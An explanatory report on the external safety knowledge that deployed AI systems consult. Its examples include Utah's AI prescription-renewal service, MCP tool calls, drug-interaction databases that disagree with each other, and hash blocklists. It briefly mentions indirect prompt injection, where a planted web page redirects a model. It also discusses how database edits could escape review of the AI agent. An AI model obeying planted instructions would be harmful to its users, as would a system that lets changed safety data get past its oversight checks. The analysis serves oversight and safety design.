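# Who curates, versions and updates the safety knowledge that deployed AI systems consult

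## What external safety knowledge is and how an AI system consults it

External safety knowledge is information about hazards or rules that an AI system consults while it runs, and that people store and maintain outside the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output). Examples include drug-interaction databases, lists of banned files or web addresses, and written content policies that software gives to a model along with a post to judge. The people who update these sources often work for a different organisation from the one that trained the model.

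Doctronic's prescription renewal service in Utah is a working example. A resident whose refills have run out opens the company's website, proves their identity and location, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and an AI agent interviews the patient about side effects, allergies, new diagnoses and other medicines. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), the system also screens for drug interactions, allergies and contraindications through First Databank, a separate company that maintains a drug database. If no concerns come up, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy; otherwise, a physician takes over.

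Suppose the patient asks to renew a prescription for apixaban, an anticoagulant, and has recently started taking ibuprofen. The combination raises the risk of bleeding. The model may well have learned this in training, but the database check depends on an entry in First Databank's files. If an editor there deleted the entry, the model might renew a prescription that it would have sent to a physician the day before, even though its weights had not changed.

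A safety artifact is one separately maintained piece of external safety knowledge. A file, list or document around an AI system counts as one if it contains information about hazards or rules and editing it would change the system's behaviour without changing the model's weights. This test applies to the whole system because ordinary code around a model can block or release an action without the model's involvement.

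The Utah service depends on a second artifact of this kind. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, forbids the agent to renew any drug outside an attached formulary. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article that first appeared in JAMA Health Forum, puts the number of drugs at 192. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing one of them, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. Deleting that line from the formulary would send patients who could have renewed flecainide in minutes to a physician instead, without anyone having to retrain the system.

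### Three ways to consult a source

A drug interaction check queries a database on another company's computers. Developers can build a custom connection to each database or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents call outside tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026, its main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's own release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Drug-data companies now offer MCP services too. First Databank has launched one (Pennic, *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge*, 2026), and Wolters Kluwer has opened a similar service to selected developers (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

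Under MCP the AI application contains a client, and whoever offers the data runs a server. An interaction check would go like this:

1. The client requests the server's list of tools. Each tool comes with a name, a description in plain language and a schema for its inputs, which here would be a set of drug names.
2. The client supplies these descriptions to the model. When the conversation makes a tool relevant, the model generates a structured call containing the tool's name and the arguments, "apixaban" and "ibuprofen".
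3. The client forwards the call. The server runs the query against the database behind it and returns a result, as text or as structured fields.
4. The client adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

The database itself never enters the model. Only the answer to one question does, and it has no effect on the weights.

The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the conversation. This is an awkward default for a safety check, because even an excellent database can't help when the model fails to call it. The specification allows other designs, and a cautious developer would have the program run the check at every renewal. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse a call and that clients log tool use for audit. Wolters Kluwer's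 *Exploring MCP* (2026) points out that the server's owner can keep its own record of what the agent requested and received.

Outside changes can also affect the system in a less obvious way, through tool descriptions. A server may change its list of tools over time, and the model uses the descriptions in that list to choose one. Rewording a description could therefore change how often the model runs the check, even if every drug fact in the database stays the same.

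Matching against a list is simpler. A program puts an item into a standard form and checks whether it matches an entry. Utah's formulary is a list of permitted items. It uses generic names and lists combinations separately, so lisinopril is one entry and lisinopril with hydrochlorothiazide is another. A program would have to convert the brand name on a pill bottle to the generic name before checking it. A blocklist instead contains items that the system must refuse or flag. For images and other files, the standard form is often a hash, a short fingerprint that lets a platform recognise a known file without storing a copy. Matching involves no judgement, because what belongs on the list has already been decided. An item that nobody has added to a blocklist gets through.

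Developers can also put a rule into the model's input, a practice called policy-as-prompt. Someone writes the policy in ordinary language, software places that text next to the case, and the model uses it to decide the case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model, judges in this way whether posts or another model's outputs break a policy. Some rules in Utah's memorandum would also suit this method. The memorandum proposes that before each apixaban refill, the agent should screen for signs such as unusual bruising and for newly started ibuprofen-type painkillers, and send the case to a physician if any answer is positive. Doctronic could program this as a fixed questionnaire or paste it into the agent's instructions. If it were pasted, much would depend on how the model interprets the text. A patient who mentions a bruise from bumping into a table may or may not count as having unusual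 bruising, and a small change of wording could change the decision.

### Knowledge that training puts into the weights

A model also holds safety knowledge in its weights. During training, the developer adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs improve, and no line in the resulting model corresponds to a single fact, such as the interaction between apixaban and ibuprofen. Correcting one fact usually requires more training, which can disturb others. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in guard models that developers fine-tune on labelled examples, where the policies become coupled to the parameters and are hard to access and modify individually.

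Doctronic's agent uses both kinds of knowledge. The company's proposal to the state describes the AI as "trained on established medical protocols", while the formulary, prescription history and interaction data come from external sources.

Outside knowledge is easier to correct and inspect, but whether it also improves answers depends on the product. According to Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, the clinical AI company Doximity released research in October 2026 in which its dose verification tool outperformed general-use models, which it described as rife with errors. This is weak evidence about the effect of lookup, because Doximity makes the winning tool and a specialised product differs from a general chatbot in more than where it gets its doses. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) provides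 contrary evidence from OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. The researchers found that its errors included a dangerously high drug dose and misread research.

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026), a position paper on what information reaches a model when it makes a decision, names several ways this can go wrong. In an availability failure, the system cannot reach the relevant information. In a fidelity failure, the information is distorted on the way, for instance by a summary that drops an exception. In a selection failure, it is left out of the input or arrives too late. In a utilization failure, the model receives the right information but does not use it properly. Misread research looks like a utilization failure. The Utah service is exposed to availability failures because, according to the state's memorandum, Surescripts records list prescription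 fills and do not reliably contain laboratory results. A query could return a patient's complete history of apixaban refills without showing that the patient's kidneys are failing.

### Harder cases for the test

Companies often write a content policy for the people who label training examples. If the company edits that policy after training, the model's behaviour doesn't change until someone relabels the data and retrains the model. The policy shaped the model, but it is not external safety knowledge for the running system. The same is true of a published behaviour document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, to the extent that the company trains its models to follow the text and the models do not look it up. If the same text is put into the model's input, an edit takes effect with the next request, so the test classifies a particular use of a document rather than the document itself.

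A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, is clearly external knowledge. Whether it is also *safety* knowledge depends on its content. An instruction never to suggest doses for children qualifies, but one to keep a friendly tone does not. Coding agents use project files such as CLAUDE.md in a similar way. Qiu notes that these files carry conventions from one session to the next while the model's weights stay fixed.

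A web page that the model happens to retrieve is harder to classify. If the page gives a wrong maximum dose and the model repeats it, editing the page would have changed the answer, so the page passes the test for that conversation. But nobody chose it as a safety source, its author may not know that an AI system read it, and the next search may return a different page. It seems right to call it ungoverned external safety knowledge. Retrieving web pages also exposes the model to indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a page to redirect the model.

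PolicyMem is a borderline case of external memory. Bei and colleagues store each policy as a written description plus a subspace that a trained encoder computes from it. The system turns each conversation into a unit vector *z* and scores it against the policy as ‖*U*ᵀ*z*‖², where *U* is an orthonormal basis of the subspace. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the conversation lies close to the subspace. Inserting or removing a policy changes only that policy's entry, so the memory is external by the test. But the procedure for adding a policy includes a short round of training on a few examples, which can shift existing entries. Even without training, a new entry can flip the overall safe-or-unsafe verdict on a conversation, because the verdict depends on summary statistics over all the scores.

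### From source to model

A fact about the world usually passes through several organisations, or several teams in one organisation, before an AI system acts on it. The curator is the person or body that decides what a safety artifact contains. The integrator connects the artifact to the AI system, and the deployer puts the system to use.

| Link | In the Utah service | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
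| Source | Clinical studies, prescribing information, reports of harm | The facts that a curator has to work with |
| Curator | First Databank for interactions; for the formulary, Doctronic's clinicians, outside reviewers and the state | Which entries exist and how they read |
| Integrator | Doctronic | Which data the agent can query, how drug names map to entries, which results count as a flag |
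| Deployer | Doctronic, within its agreement with Utah | What follows a flag, who may use the service, when a physician reviews |
| Model | The AI agent | What it elicits from the patient, what a call contains, how a result affects the decision |

Doctronic holds two of these roles and part of a third, but in other cases different organizations hold them. Artera, a patient communications company and an early user of First Databank's MCP server, integrates the data into agents that work with hospital record systems. The health systems that run those agents would then be the deployers.

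Later steps in the chain can undo the work of earlier ones. First Databank might add a warning about taking ibuprofen with another drug, but it would have no effect if the system's integrator had asked only for more severe warnings, or if the patient never mentioned the ibuprofen. Even a careful deployer cannot act on a hazard that the curator has not entered, unless the model or a reviewing physician happens to know of it. Several parties can also shape a single artifact. Doctronic's clinical team drew up the formulary, Utah-licensed experts recommended removing several drugs before launch, and the state now wants further changes.

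### Why a safety evaluation can go out of date

Qiu writes a model as *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*d* | *c*), the probability of a decision *d* given the weights θ and the context *c*, which is everything in the model's input at that moment. A safety evaluation samples decisions for the contexts that the testers supplied. Even if the developer then freezes θ, *c* still changes whenever someone edits a policy or a database returns a different entry, and the model makes decisions in contexts that nobody tested. Qiu warns that repeated changes to the context can shift what a system refuses and how far it defers to users. The paper gives a reason to expect such shifts, but it reports no experiments and does not estimate how common or how large they are.

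Under the Utah agreement, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check every decision afterwards, and from then on they review between 5 and 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic's proposal provides for regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters as medical evidence emerges. But the review stages advance with the number of patients, so an edit to the interaction data after the 1,250th patient would not bring back a physician's check of every decision, however large the edit's effect. Doctronic also promises automated review of all patient interactions by a language model, a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. The quarterly analysis could easily miss a deleted warning, though, because the affected renewals might never be escalated to a physician.

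Qiu recommends evaluating behaviour again after updates and recording versions of both the model and the outside material. Qiu also asks that operators be able to audit a rollback of the outside material separately from a rollback of the model. Otherwise, an engineer who responds to a harmful update by restoring last month's model could leave the faulty database entry in place.

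## Who decides what a drug-interaction database says

Whether an AI agent receives a warning about combining apixaban with ibuprofen depends on the judgement of editors, most of whom work for private companies. Commercial vendors create, maintain and sell the great majority of the interaction content in American prescribing and pharmacy software, and each evaluates interactions in its own way (Tilson, Hines and colleagues, *Recommendations for Selecting Drug-Drug Interactions for Clinical Decision Support*, 2016). The vendors' lists overlap much less than a clinician might expect.

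### How an entry is made

An entry usually begins with a document such as a drug approval, a revised label, a trial or a case report. Wolters Kluwer's *Drug information editorial excellence and integrity* (2024) describes staff who check the research literature and industry news daily and draw on labels, clinical trials and practice guidelines.

Editors then decide whether the evidence justifies an entry. Under Merative's *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy* (2023), a human study counts if it had at least six subjects. A case report counts if it scores five or more on the Drug Interaction Probability Scale, which estimates how likely the interaction is to have caused the harm. Any contraindicated combination, meaning one that patients should not take at all, also gets an entry. Evidence only from test tubes or animals is not enough, and neither is an effect that appears only outside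 normal doses.

Whether a database lists an interaction also depends on its type. In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how the body absorbs, breaks down or removes another. In a pharmacodynamic interaction, the effects of the two drugs add up or work against each other. Apixaban, an anticoagulant, and ibuprofen are mainly a pharmacodynamic pair, since each makes bleeding more likely. Micromedex accepts additive effects for five groups in which they commonly harm patients, including anticoagulants. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, the National Drug File Support Group's *Guidelines for Interaction Entry* (2001) used to limit the interaction file, as a general rule, to pharmacokinetic interactions. Under that rule, an anticoagulant and a painkiller like ibuprofen would ordinarily have had no entry, even if the editors knew about the bleeding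 risk.

The VA's experts met by teleconference each month. They went through the medical literature, changes to official labels and updates from several published handbooks, and decided which interactions to add and how to classify them. When a new interaction involved one member of a large drug class, they reviewed the rest of the class too. Local VA sites could add their own entries, and the group automatically received notice of them so it could consider them for the national file.

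Editors also grade the severity of each interaction, but databases define their grades differently. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compares three of these scales. In the British National Formulary (BNF), "severe" means the result may threaten life or do permanent harm. Micromedex's "major" also covers interactions that call for medical intervention to prevent serious effects. The French medicines agency's Thesaurus grades interactions by what the prescriber should do, from "take into consideration" up to "contraindicated". An interaction could therefore be major in Micromedex and less than severe in the BNF without either set of editors having made a mistake.

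The last part of an entry is advice. Tilson and colleagues argue that editors who write that ciprofloxacin may raise theophylline levels should also name the consequences, which include vomiting and seizures, and recommend an action. They would also like entries to include the frequency of harm, but most of the clinical evidence comes from pharmacokinetic studies and case reports, which rarely support more than a rough estimate. Kontsioti and colleagues found that Micromedex's editors had classed only 8.73% of interactions as clearly established by controlled studies.

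Customers receive the approved entry in a later release, weekly for some databases and monthly for others.

### Who owns the databases

| Database | Who maintains it | Access |
|---|---|---|
| First Databank MedKnowledge | First Databank | Sold commercially |
| Medi-Span | Wolters Kluwer | Sold commercially |
| Lexicomp, now Lexidrug | Wolters Kluwer | Subscription |
| Micromedex | Merative, part of the investment firm Francisco Partners | Subscription |
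| Stockley's Interactions Checker | Royal Pharmaceutical Society (UK) | Subscription |
| MediQ | A psychiatric society in Aargau, Switzerland | Subscription |
| BNF | British professional bodies | Free online |
| Thesaurus | French medicines agency | Free online |

Customers can also curate the data they buy. According to VA slides, the VA now buys First Databank's data, adds its own custom entries, and uses both in its order checks.

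Outsiders have limited information about how the editors work. Wolters Kluwer reports a drug information team of more than 150 specialists, including over 70 pharmacists, and more than 260 outside consultants. Those numbers show that the company spends money on editing, but they don't measure its error rate. Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, searched the websites of three databases that Swiss clinicians use: Lexi-Interact (Lexicomp's interaction checker), MediQ and Pharmavista. None of the sites had information about possible conflicts of interest. Only Lexi-Interact's site described its procedure for grading severity, and only MediQ's described the staff. When the researchers asked, Wolters Kluwer supplied its authors' names and affiliations.

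### How far the curators disagree

For *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026), Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues checked every drug on 130 prescriptions from a public hospital in the United Arab Emirates, each of which included an anticoagulant. They used Micromedex, Lexicomp and the free website Drugs.com, which together flagged 1,143 different pairs of drugs. Only 107 pairs (9.36%) were flagged by all three databases, and 799 were flagged by just one.

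The 9.36% figure somewhat understates the overlap. Micromedex flagged only 414 pairs, so the figure could not have exceeded 36% even if the other two databases had contained every one of them. The databases overlap more when compared two at a time. For example, Lexicomp also contained 235 of Micromedex's 414 pairs, or 57%. A hospital that switched from Micromedex to Lexicomp would still lose the other 43% of Micromedex's warnings.

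A study of a different group of patients found more overlap between the lists and a wider gap in severity ratings. Hecker, Frahm and colleagues (2022), in *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, checked the medicines of 627 patients at two German hospitals against Stockley's, Drugs.com and MediQ. The databases flagged 1,684 different drug pairs, and 318 of them (18.9%) were in all three. Stockley's rated 37.4% of its pairs as severe, compared with 14.4% for Drugs.com and 0.9% for MediQ. Stockley's rated as severe 110 pairs that MediQ rated as mild.

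Studies that start from real prescriptions give more weight to drugs that people actually take together. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, worked from the checkers' own lists, without patients. In July and August 2025 they extracted every drug that Micromedex, Lexi-Interact, Epocrates, Medscape or Drugs.com listed as interacting with any of six SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. All five checkers agreed on between 12% of the listed drugs (for sertraline) and 20% (for citalopram). At least one checker rated 565 drugs as severe in combination with sertraline, but all five gave that rating to only six. Micromedex had 443 entries for sertraline, of which 430 were severe and none minor. Editors who deliberately left out trivial interactions would produce a similar list.

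Researchers often summarise agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the 107 pairs that all three of their databases listed, Shareef and colleagues calculated 0.16 for severity and 0.06 for management advice. The choice of formula affects such results. From the same risk ratings in the Swiss databases, Coumau and colleagues got a kappa of 0.131 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.324, neither of which suggests that the databases are interchangeable. AC1 is an alternative measure that works better when most items fall into one category.

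### One pair, two answers

These pairs come from the examples that Shareef and colleagues published:

| Drug pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin and dabigatran | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Minor, no action |
| Amiodarone and clopidogrel | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Moderate, monitor |
| Diclofenac and rivaroxaban | Major, monitor | Minor, monitor | Moderate, monitor |
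| Carbamazepine and rivaroxaban | Major, avoid | Major, avoid | Major, avoid |

Suppose a physician asks an AI assistant whether a patient on dabigatran, an anticoagulant, can start atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. If the assistant queries Micromedex and follows the result, it will advise against the combination. If it queries Lexicomp instead, it will say that no action is needed. Both suppliers rate the evidence on this pair as good, so the rating would not warn the physician that the other supplier reached the opposite conclusion.

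All three databases recommend monitoring patients who take diclofenac with rivaroxaban, but each gives the interaction a different severity grade. If the integrator passes on only "major" interactions, only Micromedex's advice to monitor gets through.

Hecker and colleagues recommend that clinicians use more than one database. An integrator could also connect several, but would then need a rule for handling conflicts between them. Among the German patients, 336 pairs received a severe rating from at least one database, but only six received one from all three. A system that warned about any severe rating would therefore flag 56 times as many pairs as one that required all three databases to agree. Whoever chose the rule would be making an editorial decision at least as large as most that the databases' own editors make.

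### Whether disagreement means error

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in scope. Kontsioti and colleagues compared the full contents of the BNF, the Thesaurus and Micromedex, and found that only 5.74% of 121,351 interacting pairs were in all three. But the British BNF and the French Thesaurus cover only medicines licensed in their own countries, while Micromedex covers almost twice as many drugs as either. When the researchers kept only the drugs that all three sources covered, the shared proportion rose to 15.59%, but more than half of the remaining pairs were still in only one source.

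Inclusion rules account for more of the gap. A curator that leaves out weak interactions will disagree with one that lists them, even if both read the same studies in the same way. If inclusion rules explained the whole gap, the databases should agree on the most dangerous combinations, and to some extent they do. In the Swiss comparison, kappa was 0.398 for high-risk interactions and about 0.05 for both moderate and low-risk ones. The databases agreed on drugs that strongly change how the body handles anticoagulants, such as ketoconazole and St John's wort. But agreement is far from complete, since all five checkers agreed on only six severe sertraline interactions out of 565.

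Part of the measured disagreement between databases may come from the researchers' methods. To compare the databases' advice, Shareef and colleagues had to translate each publisher's terms into five common categories, and they put "therapy modification" in the same category as "avoid". They acknowledge that publishers may mean different things by such terms.

A few cases do look like mistakes. In the 2019 edition of the Thesaurus, paroxetine with tramadol had the lowest grade, although the BNF rated the pair as severe and Micromedex as major. Paroxetine blocks the enzyme that turns tramadol into its active form, and the combination also raises the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin activity. In 2020 the French agency raised the pair to "not recommended". Databases probably also overstate some risks. Seven of the German patients were taking paracetamol with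 ibuprofen, a common combination for pain and fever. Stockley's rated it as severe, MediQ rated it as mild and Drugs.com had no entry. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers may include too much because they fear legal consequences for omissions.

To find out which database is right about a disputed pair, researchers would have to follow patients who take both drugs and record what happens to them. Neither the study by Shareef and colleagues nor the other comparisons included this follow-up. Their results are good evidence that the choice of supplier changes the warnings, but they can't show which supplier's patients are safer.

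### Alert fatigue and the search for a shared list

The usual argument for a short list is alert fatigue, the tendency of clinicians to ignore warnings when they see too many. Tilson and colleagues report that clinicians consistently override more than 90% of interaction alerts. Merative cites a study that found a 95% override rate, and earlier estimates that range from 33% to 96%. In 2001, the VA's editors left thousands of published interactions out of the national file because they feared that trivial warnings would lead users to overlook important ones.

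An override rate is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish physicians who had good reason to proceed from those who clicked without reading. Merative says its streamlined alerts will reduce noise and the risk of fatigue. Its policy document cites general research on alert fatigue but doesn't give override rates for Micromedex before and after the change, or count the harmful interactions that the stricter rules might leave out.

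One way to limit the number of alerts is to agree on a shared list of the interactions that most deserve one. The US federal office that coordinates health information technology commissioned such a list, and an expert panel settled on 360 pairs involving 86 drugs. Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015), in *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, tested it on a year of prescriptions from the Washington, D.C. area. Across about 45 million pairs of drugs that patients had received together, the list would have raised 26,672 alerts, while DrugBank, a public research database, would have raised 1,170,693, or 44 times as many. The study did not examine how much harm the additional alerts might have prevented.

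Peters and colleagues also checked whether existing databases contained the 360 pairs. Multum, a commercial database that they searched through Drugs.com, had 91% of them. DrugBank had 59%, and the VA's public interaction data had 58%. The two public sources each missed about two-fifths of the combinations that the panel considered most critical, and it is hard to justify leaving those out to prevent alert fatigue.

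A fixed list soon goes out of date, so Tilson and colleagues proposed a permanent national panel with public funding. Experts would grade the evidence, publish their reasoning and manage conflicts of interest, and clinicians could petition them to add or downgrade an entry. The panel would review the list at least once a year, and software could retrieve it over the web. The list would use no more than three grades. The highest would interrupt the clinician, the middle one would show a notice, and the lowest would generally produce no warning. The 20-member group that proposed this included employees of First Databank, Lexicomp and Multum. Ten years later, Shareef and colleagues were still calling on regulators to create a common standard.

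### AI agents as readers of the databases

AI agents can now query some of these databases directly, through Model Context Protocol servers such as First Databank's MedProof and Wolters Kluwer's service for Medi-Span. OpenAI's API has offered a healthcare index as another route since November 2026.

Vendors argue that connecting an agent to a curated database will make its answers more reliable. That depends on both the quality of the data and how the agent uses it. The comparison studies partly test the quality of the data, and they give reason to doubt that one respected database is enough to determine what an agent should advise. None of them included a model, so they don't show how well an agent uses the data. A useful experiment would give the same model the same cases with no database, with one database and with a rival database, then have clinicians score the advice without knowing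 which database, if any, the model had used.

Curators have also designed these lists around how many warnings a person can attend to. An agent can read 50 minor warnings as easily as one, so it might do better with a longer list than a physician would want. That advantage disappears if the agent refers every warning to a person. In a service like Utah's, where a physician takes over whenever the software raises a concern, a longer list could move the alert fatigue to that physician.

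An empty result is harder for an agent to interpret, because it can mean either that a pair of drugs has no known interaction or that the database's staff have not assessed the pair. MediQ distinguishes between the two. Hecker and colleagues treated them as equivalent to keep their comparison simple, which does no harm in a count of entries. If a server did the same, the model could not tell them apart. Xu and colleagues found that Lexi-Interact and Medscape listed an interaction between levofloxacin and fluoxetine, while the other three checkers did not. An agent that used one of those three could easily tell a clinician that there was no interaction, when the checker only lacked an entry for the pair.

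### When a curator withdraws

A curator can also stop publishing its data. For years the VA released its interaction data to the public as part of a drug terminology called NDF-RT, and app developers used it through a free service from the US National Library of Medicine. The interaction data disappeared from NDF-RT in November 2014, probably because the VA was replacing its open data with a proprietary source. *Evaluation of Some Open Source Data Alternatives for Drug Interaction Information* (Henderson, 2014) had described that replacement in August. Henderson wrote for outside users of the VA's software, so this is not the VA's own explanation.

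Peters and colleagues, who worked on the library's service, chose DrugBank as the replacement and called the solution "far from ideal". DrugBank contained only 30% of the interactions in NDF-RT and had no severity grades. It lacked the interaction between amlodipine and simvastatin, a pair that patients in the Washington data had received together 76,980 times. Based on the 2014 data, an app that relied on the library's service would have lost that warning without any change to its own code.

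The replacement lasted about nine years. On 3 July 2023 the National Library of Medicine announced that the interaction service would end on or about 2 January 2024, and its *FAQs* confirm that the service closed on that date. Neither page gives a reason. The library named the service's sources, DrugBank and the high-priority list, and noted that they might still be available elsewhere.

Customers of commercial databases can also be left with data that is no longer updated. In *Transitioning to API v2 and the Medi-Span Drug Database*, the electronic prescribing firm DoseSpot told clients that the Lexicomp data on its platform would stop updating. They had to begin moving to Medi-Span before 30 April 2024, which required work from their own developers. DoseSpot warned that clients who had not started could be putting patients at risk.

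Those clients at least had a deadline and a successor database. A user of OpenEMR, a free medical records program, discovered that its interaction check had stopped working only by testing it. In *Drug interaction not working*, a thread on the project's forum, the user mkm1971 reported entering ibuprofen and warfarin, an older anticoagulant, and getting no warning. Another participant traced the fault to the prescription screen, which still contacted the library's closed service, received nothing and displayed "No interactions found". The program's maintainers did not confirm these users' reports in the thread. The participant who traced the fault has written a substitute that uses a different public database. By their own count, it finds 91% of the high-priority pairs that can still be tested, but only 29% of the interactions that the library used to supply from DrugBank.

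## Who adds and removes entries on blocklists

A clinician can override a drug warning, but a user whose upload matches a blocklist entry often just gets a refusal. Most users never see the list. Curators who list child abuse material or dangerous DNA have good reasons to keep the contents private, but this secrecy makes their mistakes harder to find than those in a drug database.

### How a match works

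In exact matching, a program computes a cryptographic hash of a file and looks for the identical string on the list. Different files almost never share such a hash by accident, so false matches are very rare, but misses are easy to produce. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that compiles lists of child sexual abuse material, explains in *Our Methodology and Data Standards* that altering a single pixel gives an image a completely new hash, so the old entry no longer matches it.

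Normalised matching removes unimportant differences before comparing text with the blocklist. Suppose a company's chatbot must not discuss an unannounced product with the codename Falcon. An exact match on "Falcon" misses "FALCON", while a program that first converts everything to lower case catches both. But it also blocks a customer's question about how fast a falcon flies, and it misses an employee's message about "the bird project".

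Perceptual matching gives similar images similar hashes. Microsoft co-developed one such system, PhotoDNA, and Meta released another, PDQ, as open source, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. If *h*(*x*) is the hash of an uploaded image, *h*(*y*) is a hash on the list and *d* counts the bits in which they differ, the program reports a match when

*d*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) ≤ *t*

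where *t* is a threshold that somebody has to choose. Real hashes are much longer, but eight bits are enough to show both kinds of error. Here the listed image has the hash 10110100 and *t* is 2:

| Uploaded image | Hash | Differing bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-saved copy of the listed image | 10110110 | 1 | Correct match |
| Unrelated photograph | 10010110 | 2 | False match |
| Heavily cropped copy of the listed image | 11100101 | 3 | Miss |

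Lowering *t* to 1 would remove the false match with the unrelated photograph but still miss the cropped copy. Raising it to 3 would catch the cropped copy but keep the false match. Engineers describe this trade-off using precision (the share of matches that are correct) and recall (the share of listed content that the program finds).

The platform usually sets the threshold, so two platforms with the same list can block different things. For intimate images shared without consent, *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), by the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, would have platforms review the balance behind their threshold at least every six months and keep a written record of how they decided on it.

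### When the list cannot be reached

A program also needs a rule for what to do when the list, or the service that checks it, doesn't respond. A system that fails closed refuses everything until the check works again, while one that fails open lets everything through. The OpenEMR prescription screen failed open when it displayed "No interactions found" after its data service had shut down, and it gave the clinician no sign that the check had failed.

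MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy* documents how a commercial AI filter handles failed checks. MuleSoft's gateway sends users' prompts and the model's replies to a Microsoft service, which checks them for harmful content and against any blocklists the customer has written. If the service returns an error or takes too long (five seconds by default), the gateway rejects the request, unless the customer has switched on "Fail Open", which lets traffic continue without moderation. In both modes the gateway records that the service was unavailable, so an engineer can later work out which conversations went unchecked.

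The person who configures the gateway, normally someone at the integrator or deployer, therefore decides whether it fails open or closed. The right choice depends on the list. A company that only wants to protect a codename might reasonably keep its chatbot running through an outage, but failing open is much harder to defend when one missed item could do serious harm. Failing closed also protects less than a buyer might assume, because the gateway never moderates replies that the model streams to the user piece by piece, even when the service is working.

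A platform that stores its own copy of a list can also keep using the last copy it received. It then misses newer entries and still blocks anything the curator has since removed.

### Who the curators are

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assess images under UK criminal law, using the Sentencing Council's categories. Its trustees and its Funding Council, which represents paying members, approve the policy for listing a web address, according to the IWF's *URL blocking FAQs*. The IWF told Ofcom in a consultation response that the internet industry provides almost all of its funding.

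The foundation maintains separate lists of web addresses and hashes. IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* reports that 260,699 different addresses were listed during 2025, with an average of 6,923 on any given day, so each address spent about ten days on the list on average. Staff check every address daily and remove it the same day if the material has gone. The hash list has 3,224,085 entries. Hashes don't expire in the same way, since the file a hash identifies can reappear anywhere, and a mistaken hash could stay on the list indefinitely.

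In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit organisation, applies the federal legal definition of child pornography. Techdirt describes two court decisions, *Keith* and *Ackerman*, that treated NCMEC as an agent of the government when it examined reported images. Technology companies can choose whether to use its hashes, which are free. NCMEC's sharing platform also carries hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, according to Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*. A mistake by an analyst in Britain could therefore reach companies that have never dealt with the IWF.

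Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Member companies add hashes of terrorist content to a shared database, and each member decides what to do about a match. Governments disagree about which groups are terrorists, so members have no single statute to apply. Context also matters, because a journalist and a recruiter may post the same clip, and both copies will have the same hash.

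Customers who write their own lists in commercial AI filters have the most freedom. MuleSoft's sample configuration includes lists called "competitor-names" and "internal-codenames", neither of which has much to do with safety. When an entry blocks a request, the sample error message gives "blocklist" as the reason but doesn't identify the entry.

| Curator | Standard for an entry | Outside review | Where an affected person can appeal |
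|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | UK criminal law | Periodic independent inspections | The IWF, then the police, then a tribunal |
| NCMEC | US federal definition | Full audit of the hash list in 2023 | Usually the platform that acted on the match |
| GIFCT | Categories that the forum has adopted | Mainly other members | The platform that acted on the match |
| Customer of an AI filter | The customer's own choice | None required | The customer, if it offers an appeal |

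The IWF, NCMEC and GIFCT supply lists but do not do the blocking themselves, whereas a customer's own list takes effect in the filter the customer configures. After a fault in Virgin Media's filter displayed a notice that wrongly pointed customers to the IWF's list, people complained to the IWF about blocks it had not caused and could not lift, and the IWF had to explain its limited role.

### The Wikipedia listing of 2008

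In December 2008 the IWF received a report about Wikipedia's article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 Scorpions album whose original cover showed a naked girl. IWF analysts judged the image potentially illegal. The page was hosted outside the UK, so they added its address to the blocklist that subscribing internet providers used.

*IWF Annual Report* (2009), a blog post that reprints the foundation's own account, reports that some providers' filters made all of their customers appear to Wikipedia to be using the same internet address. Wikipedia used those addresses to control vandalism, and its defences ended up blocking anonymous British users from editing altogether. The IWF had not foreseen that this combination of filter design and anti-vandalism rules would let an entry about one page disrupt the whole site.

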